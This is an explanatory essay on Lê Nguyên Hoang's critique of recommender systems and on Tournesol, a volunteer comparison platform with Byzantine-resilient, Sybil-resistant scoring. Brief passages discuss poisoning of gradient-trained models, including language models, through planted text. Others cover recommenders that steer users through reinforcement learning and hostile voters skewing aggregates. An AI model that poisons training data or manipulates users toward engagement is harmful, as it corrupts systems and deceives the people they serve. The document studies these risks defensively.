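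A slightly wrong measure can also get worse as a machine optimizes it. Hoang cites his work with El Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault, in which pushing a measure high enough makes its correlation with the goal negative if the gap between the two occasionally takes extreme values. This could happen with watch time. Among ordinary videos, the ones people watch longer may well be better, but the most extreme watch times may be due to compulsion.

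Hoang expected the roadmap to contain gaps and "false good ideas". In a forum comment, he conceded that building a near-perfect recommender system was far out of reach and would amount to solving human-level AI safety. He still thought many small changes could make existing systems much better. This makes "robustly beneficial" more useful as a research direction than as a standard a regulator could test.

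### The podcast

Hoang and El Mhamdi continued the discussion in 2020 on Robustly Beneficial, a podcast they co-hosted with Louis. They aimed to discuss one paper on AI ethics each week, explaining its main ideas and limits and suggesting further research. Episodes ran from about 18 minutes to just over an hour, and many linked to an accompanying wiki. The format suited readers of research more than Science4All's general audience.

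Of the episodes numbered 4 to 23, only four are mainly about social media. Others deal with autonomous weapons, contact tracing, preference learning and a proposal to make AI systems debate each other so that humans can judge them. One goes through Hoang's roadmap, and another returns to adaptive clinical trials, a topic from his Bayesian series, using several of the same sources. The hosts also discussed a paper in *PNAS* which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. This is a problem for proposals to counter filter bubbles by mixing in videos from the other side, and Hoang cites it in the roadmap as an example of an unforeseen side effect.

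### Getting good videos seen

In December 2020, Hoang made the case to science communication researchers in the journal *Frontiers in Communication*. He argued that good videos already exist on widely covered topics, such as vaccination and climate change, and that the bottleneck is getting people to see them, so YouTube's algorithm matters more than any producer.

Hoang made a simple estimate of how many more views a good science video would get if YouTube recommended it more often. YouTube's chief product officer had said in 2018 that 70% of views came from recommendations. At that rate, a video with 100 views would get 70 of them from recommendations. If YouTube recommended it twice as often, those 70 would become 140 and the other 30 would stay the same, for a total of 170, a gain of 70%. In general, if a share s of views comes from recommendations and YouTube multiplies them by k, total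 views grow by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1).

Hoang calls this a first-order approximation and leaves open whether further effects would raise or lower it. New viewers might share the video or subscribe, but they might click less often than the existing audience. In a survey he cites, around 85% of viewers of selected German science channels were already interested in natural science, which makes the second effect plausible.

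His main example is a video he helped to make. On 14 March 2020, three days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, 39 French science YouTubers released *Coronavirus : Chaque JOUR compte* ("Coronavirus: every day counts"). They urged people to keep their distance and, if possible, stay at home. The video appeared on at least 28 channels and drew half a million views in total.

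Hoang estimated that the video might have saved about ten lives. He assumed that half the population was already careful, and that being careful cut the number of people each infected person infects from 2 to 0.8. He also assumed that 80% of the viewers were careful before watching and that the video persuaded half of the others. If each view counts as one person, the video reached 100,000 careless viewers and persuaded 50,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand people in France. He then projected exponential growth over eight weeks.

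Hoang warns that the result is very sensitive to these assumptions and should be taken with "a huge grain of salt". He gives no data for the persuasion rate, on which the rest of the calculation depends. France also went into lockdown three days after the release, which kept careless people at home whether or not they had seen the video.

He adds that with 10 million views, the video might have saved hundreds of lives, and that YouTube could easily design its algorithm to deliver such an audience. If 70% of the video's views came from recommendations, YouTube would have had to recommend it about 28 times as often to reach 10 million, with viewers still clicking at the same rate.

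### Mute news, demotion and removal

Mute news is important information that few people see because less important content crowds it out. Hoang thinks it may be a greater concern than fake news. Deleting false videos doesn't help, because true but trivial videos compete for the same attention. He therefore wants platforms to identify the best content and flood YouTube with it.

Someone then has to decide what is important. Hoang suggests that a video in favour of eating less meat deserves more promotion than one in favour of local food, because eating less meat has a larger environmental effect. Others will rank subjects differently, and he does not expect full agreement. He proposes the Tournesol platform as a remedy.

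Hoang leans towards demoting harmful videos, which means leaving them online but recommending them less. In June 2020, YouTube announced that it had removed 200,000 videos under its policy on medical misinformation. Hoang welcomed its consultation with health authorities but worried that removals look like censorship and feed conspiracy theories. Facebook found that when it only removed content, users posted the most extreme material the rules allowed, because that material spread best. It then began recommending posts less the closer they came to breaking the rules, to give users a reason to post milder material.

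Hoang says that the choice between the two needs more research. A video review of studies on YouTube, summarised in the forum post *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you*, offers a point in favour of removal. According to the reviewer, YouTube reduced the reach of radicalising content largely by taking the videos down.

### What recommendations do to viewers

The 70% figure comes from YouTube, and Hoang was still using it in February 2021, in the notice for his talk *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (Hoang, 2021). In September of that year, Google (2021) said only that recommendations drive more than half of views, and more than either subscriptions or search. If the share were exactly half, doubling the recommendations of good videos would raise their reach by 50% instead of 70%. The two figures may also measure different things, because Hoang counts the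 ranking of search results as part of the algorithm's work, while Google lists search separately.

The evidence on how far those views change what people believe is mixed. Some of the studies in the video review found that YouTube's algorithm contributes to radicalisation, and others found that it doesn't. All of them are weakened by the fact that outside researchers seldom have access to real users' accounts or to YouTube's data. People also meet the same ideas on other websites and from other people, so it is hard to isolate YouTube's effect. Hoang's claim about reach is therefore much better supported than the book's claims about harm. His call for more transparency makes sense whichever studies are right, because YouTube holds the data that could settle the dispute.

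A commenter on *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also raised a theoretical doubt about whether recommender systems steer people at all. The commenter pointed out that engineers usually score a predictive model on past data, which the model cannot influence, so nothing in that process favours a model that makes users more predictable. The reply was that the problem arises with reinforcement learning, where rewards depend on how users respond, and that YouTube had tried a recommendation algorithm of this kind. Even a purely predictive model can do harm, though, if it correctly predicts that someone will watch one more misleading video and the platform ranks videos by that prediction.

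More recent research shows that beliefs about YouTube's algorithm also influence which videos people make, which Hoang's estimate leaves out. For *Behind the screens*, Walter and Friesike worked from January 2022 to January 2024 with a German public broadcaster and a team of social scientists, helping to make science videos for YouTube. The broadcaster's consultants could not see how the algorithm worked, so they inferred rules from what they believed about it. They told the scientists to avoid sounding academic, to answer one everyday need per video, and to persuade first and explain later. This complicates the idea that good videos exist and only lack promotion, because better recommendations might also lead people to make better videos.

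### Recommender systems and more capable AI

Many people in AI safety worry mainly about systems that match or exceed human abilities, and recommender systems can look like a distraction to them. Hoang and El Mhamdi also regarded a future superintelligence as a major issue, according to Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020). In the roadmap, Hoang suggested giving even simple algorithms a "seed of alignment" if they might keep improving themselves, so that their alignment could grow with their abilities.

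On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang argued from his critics' own premise that a machine's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue something as pointless as making paperclips. Anyone who believes this, he wrote, should worry about the most sophisticated maximisers that exist, which seemed to be recommender systems, given the money and computing power behind them. He also warned against assuming that such systems are simple, because YouTube receives 500 hours of new video a minute and no human can review what its algorithm learns from. He added the philosopher Toby Ord's point about risk factors, conditions that make catastrophes more likely without causing them directly. *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs*, a later post to which Hoang contributed comments, develops this point and calls recommender systems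 an amplifier of existential risk, because they degrade the information societies rely on.

The argument from sophistication is weaker now than in early 2020, when Hoang could still count YouTube's recommender system among "today's most powerful AIs" in his talk *The fabulous endeavor* (Hoang, 2020). By 2026, language models that work as agents can do far more, and they are better examples for people worried about capable machines to study. The argument from risk factors holds up better because it depends on how many people a system influences, not how sophisticated it is.

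Hoang now faces a wider range of questions. A long podcast interview from 2023 or later starts with recommender systems and mute news, then turns to human-level AI, OpenAI, open-source models, a pause in AI development and a "presumption of non-compliance", under which a system would count as breaking the rules until its maker showed otherwise. In his roadmap, he wrote that a safety measure is useful only if all the most powerful algorithms are subject to it, and that developers may reject one that reduces performance too much. This suggests he would expect a pause by a single company to achieve little.

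His work with El Mhamdi is also relevant to language models, which learn by gradients from text that anyone can write. El Mhamdi said in 2019 that his results applied to any system that learns this way. Attackers are less of a threat when one company trains a model on its own computers, because they can plant misleading text but can't send false corrections directly.

Hoang's concern about recommendation algorithms still has support in France. *L'IA n'est pas sans danger* (Maisonneuve, 2026), a LinkedIn post from May, names him among the experts on AI's dangers who inspire its author, and credits him with explaining the "invisible ravages" of these algorithms on democracies. A month later, *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique* (Académie des technologies, 2026) listed recommendation algorithms, digital networks and certain uses of AI among the forces that amplify toxic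 information. The Académie thus combines into one problem what Hoang's critics had set against each other. But it defines toxic information as false or manipulative content, which excludes mute news, possibly the greater concern in Hoang's view.

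## Tournesol and the case for democratic control of recommendations

Hoang wanted YouTube to promote its best videos. His answer to who should choose them was Tournesol (French for "sunflower"), a website where volunteers compare videos and an algorithm turns their comparisons into public scores.

### From the problem to a tool

Hoang told VentureBeat that Tournesol came out of five years of discussions with colleagues at EPFL. He and a few friends spent a year building it in their spare time, and in April 2021 they founded a non-profit association to support it.

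*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon et al., 2021) starts from the claim that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because whoever supplies the data can steer the algorithm. Robust methods such as El Mhamdi's help only while hostile contributors are in the minority. A safe recommender system therefore needs a large set of judgements from people with verified identities.

They also have a political reason. Journalists, teachers and health officials used to decide which messages to amplify, and platforms have taken over much of that role. Tournesol is meant to give such groups a tool that works at the speed of social media. Hoang said in the VentureBeat interview that everyone, including people who never use social media, has a stake in what recommender systems distribute. That is a good argument for giving everyone a say, which is hard for Tournesol to do because its contributors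 are the people who choose to sign up.

Science4All was the obvious place to recruit contributors to Tournesol, since many of its viewers had already watched Hoang explain what was wrong with YouTube's algorithm. He also contributes, and an account called "le_science4all" appears in the 2021 paper's analysis of rating styles.

Hoang also sought help from AI alignment researchers. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* invited academics to sign up with their institutional email addresses and asked for programmers to work on the website and an Android app. According to the post, Hoang thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching human-level general intelligence within about ten years. A commenter replied that a company trying to build such a system would get there first, and the progress of language models since then supports the commenter. The post also argued that researchers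 could use Tournesol's data to study how machines learn human values, an argument that doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Comparing two videos

A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider between them. A score of 0 means the left video is far better, 100 means the right one is far better, and 50 means they are about equal. The team preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use rating scales differently. For example, a mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous viewers could get a lower reliability rating than a weaker video on another subject with more lenient reviewers.

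By default, contributors answer only one question, which of the two videos "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

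Some of these criteria put Hoang's earlier ideas into practice. "Important and actionable" favours the kind of content that he fears will become mute news. "Resilience to backfiring risks" covers whether a video is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers, which is close to what he means by robustly beneficial. Users can give more weight to the criteria they care about most and get a different ranking.

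Contributors can state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3 and can keep their ratings private. Private ratings still affect the scores, while public ones go into a database that anyone can download. The site also records response times and slider movements, which the team hopes will help separate considered judgements from snap ones.

In the early data, videos that scored well for reliability also tended to score well for clarity and resilience to backfiring. Good videos may have all these qualities, but contributors may also be rating a general impression. The team did not expect most contributors to read the definitions of the criteria.

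### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each video a score θ and assumes that the probability of someone preferring video v to video w depends only on the difference:

P(v preferred to w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵥ − θ_w)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Tournesol's algorithm finds the scores that make a contributor's choices most probable, while keeping those scores from differing too much from everyone else's. If a contributor prefers A to B and B to C, A will usually score higher than C, even if the contributor never compared A with C.

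The original model handles only a plain choice between two options, so it fits the slider badly. Tournesol's 2021 version treated the slider's distance from the middle as the force of the judgement. A slider at 60 pushed the two scores apart in the same direction as a slider at 100, but with a fifth of the initial force. At 50 there was no force, so a contributor who carefully judged two videos to be equal had the same effect as one who skipped the comparison. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

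The algorithm then chooses a global score for each video that is close to the contributors' individual scores. It penalises the distance between the global score and each individual score, so every contributor has the same pull, however extreme their score. The team calls this principle "one voter, one unit force". With many contributors, the global score approaches the median. Penalising the square of each distance would give distant scores a stronger pull and produce the mean instead.

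A contributor's pull on a video's score grows with the number of times they have compared it. After R comparisons it is R/(R + 3) of the maximum, so three comparisons give half and nine give three quarters. Another term in the formula pulls every global score towards zero. With the settings used in 2021, this meant that a single contributor could move a video at most half a point from zero, and each additional one at most another half point, so a video needed several supporters to get a high score.

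### Hostile and strategic contributors

Suppose four honest contributors give a video scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The effect of a fifth contributor depends on how the scores are combined:

| Fifth score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 22.4 | 4 |
| −100 | −17.6 | 2 |
| −1,000 | −197.6 | 2 |

A hostile contributor can push the mean as far as they like. They can also shift the median a little, but it stays between 2 and 4, the two middle scores of the honest group. Three hostile contributors out of five could set the median to any value.

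Computer scientists call a system Byzantine resilient if its results remain reliable when a minority of participants behave arbitrarily, whether from malice or by mistake.

A system is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. If five contributors honestly score a video 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3. The contributor who thinks the video deserves 5 could raise the mean to exactly 5 by claiming 15. The median would still be 3, so the contributor would gain nothing by exaggerating if the system used the median.

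Tournesol is only approximately strategyproof. The theorem behind its design does not quite apply, mainly because contributors compare videos instead of scoring each one directly. Each comparison affects two videos, so someone who wants to promote one of them might gain by marking down a rival video they like.

None of this helps if one person can open a thousand accounts, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. Tournesol therefore gives full verification to people with addresses from trusted email domains, such as EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. It does not trust Gmail, where fake accounts are easy to create. Hoang and colleagues admit that this rule excludes most potential contributors. To include more people, Tournesol lets users vouch that another account belongs to a real person with no second account, but a dishonest member could also vouch for fakes.

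### What Solidago changed

In October 2022, Hoang and his collaborators described a revised method, which became the Solidago pipeline. The method assigns voting rights instead of simply dividing accounts into verified and unverified. Trust starts from the accepted email domains and spreads through vouches, with limits on how much an attacker can gain. A generalised Bradley-Terry model also makes better use of the slider by treating a middle position as evidence that two videos deserve similar scores.

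Solidago also puts contributors on a common scale before combining their scores. In 2021, "le_science4all" tended to give extreme ratings, while another contributor, "aidjango", stayed near the middle, although the two had rated similar videos. The difference probably reflected style more than opinion. Solidago adjusts for such habits using the videos that contributors have in common, and its method limits the influence of hostile accounts.

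In August 2023, Tournesol's developers added a "presumption of non-recommendability". A video starts with a score of 0 and must reach 20, which takes at least three contributors, before the platform recommends it. Hoang applies the same reasoning to AI systems in his "presumption of non-compliance".

### Who contributes

Participation was uneven from the start. By May 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings, while the majority had supplied very few. Tournesol limits each person's influence on a video's score, so the busiest contributors cannot dominate it, but they still affect which videos get scored.

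Later posts in *Tournesol (English)*, a user-run discussion community, describe the English-language part of the site. According to one post, users had compared 11,683 videos, 40 more than a week earlier. At a rate of 500 hours a minute, YouTube receives about five million hours of new video a week. One video ranked 163rd of all time based on 16 comparisons by eight people, while another had 136 comparisons by 47 people. A member who had submitted about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos in French and English reported that nobody else had compared around half of those videos.

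The browser extension is used on a similar scale. The Firefox store listing for Tournesol has shown 1,916 users at one time and 1,707 at another. These figures exclude Chrome users. The Firefox users amount to less than 1% of Science4All's subscriber count, though watching a video about recommendation algorithms takes much less commitment than comparing videos week after week.

The contributors probably overlap heavily with the audience of Science4All and similar channels. French science channels have mostly young, male viewers, and Hoang and colleagues expected young, technology-savvy men to be over-represented on Tournesol. The email rule also favours universities and other institutions. Early contributors tended to compare videos they already thought worth recommending. A high score is therefore best read as an endorsement by committed, science-minded volunteers. It may be a better guide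 to quality than watch time, but it does not show what the public would choose.

### The limits and the team's answers

The team acknowledges most of these problems. The 2021 paper, Hoang's interview with VentureBeat and his team's reply to a commenter on the Alignment Forum post offer the following answers, several of them still only plans when they appeared:

| Limit | Answer |
|---|---|
| Some groups are under-represented | Give their members more voting weight |
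| Non-experts judge technical claims | Give experts more weight in their own field |
| Contributors may copy each other | Hide individual votes during comparisons |
| Some ratings are careless or mistaken | Ask for confidence levels, and perhaps for a comment with the most confident ratings |
| Many videos have little or no data | Suggest useful pairs, and predict scores from captions and channels |

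Reweighting votes is difficult. If women made up 10% of contributors and the team wanted them to have half the influence, each woman's vote would have to count nine times as much as a man's. A few women would then represent all the others, and people would have a reason to lie about their sex, which the site does not verify. Giving experts more weight raises a similar problem. Both measures also depart from the idea that each person has the same maximum influence, which is much of what makes the system look democratic.

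Hiding votes is a sensible precaution. VentureBeat cites research in which a single extra upvote on a comment led other people to upvote it. But Tournesol's extension displayed the collective score next to a video's likes, so contributors could see it before giving their own.

Predicting scores from captions has become more practical since 2021 because language models can now evaluate transcripts in detail. These predictions could fill many of the gaps in the data. However, the scores would then depend on the model as well as the contributors, and a company that controlled the model would gain some of the influence that Tournesol tries to take from platforms.

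### La dictature des algorithmes and the French policy debate

Tallandier published *La dictature des algorithmes* (Hoang and Fourquet, 2024) in March 2024. Hoang and his co-author, Jean-Lou Fourquet, argue that recommender systems' only objective is to capture as much attention as possible for profit. They blame these systems for isolation, compulsive use, worse mental health, mass harassment, political polarisation and calls to hatred.

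The diagnosis resembles that of *Le fabuleux chantier*, but the new book puts more emphasis on power. Hoang and Fourquet object that multinationals and authoritarian states control the algorithms, and they call for a "democratic digital transition" in which citizens take back control. Tournesol is a small working example of what that could mean. The claim about a single objective is too strong, as Facebook's demotion of borderline posts shows. But the case for democratic control doesn't depend on that claim, because even a platform with several good objectives would be choosing them for everyone else.

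France's national advisory council on digital policy, the Conseil national du numérique, was making related proposals at the time. Its *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (February 2024) points out that anyone can post on a social network but a few companies decide which posts people see. The council wanted networks to let outside organisations provide recommendation and moderation. For example, X had fewer than 100 moderators for French, and another company might offer X's users a better service.

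A month later, in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, the philosopher and council member Alombert (2024) called for both this opening of the networks and "citizen recommendation algorithms". She thought governments should limit the power of platforms before trying to control how much time people spend on screens.

This kind of access would matter a great deal to Tournesol. Hoang told VentureBeat that persuading large companies to use its scores would be "a huge challenge", probably because, judging by the council's analysis, platforms that make their money from attention would lose revenue if they opened up. Without their cooperation, Tournesol depends on people visiting its site or installing an extension that adds its recommendations to YouTube's home page. Another independent tool, YouChoose, bases its alternative YouTube recommendations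 mainly on those of video makers, but also draws on Tournesol's contributors.

The idea of opening up recommendations has since reached the French parliament. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), a National Assembly inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors recommended in September 2025 that EU law require "algorithmic pluralism", modelled on the principle of media pluralism.

Pluralism, in which users choose among many recommender systems, would let Tournesol be one of the options, but Hoang has a different goal. Some users will choose a system that feeds them conspiracy theories or hatred, and their choice will affect other people. Hoang therefore wants a collective judgement about what should spread widely. That would need far broader participation than Tournesol has. Until then, letting users choose is easier to justify than giving any one group's scores authority over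 everyone's recommendations.
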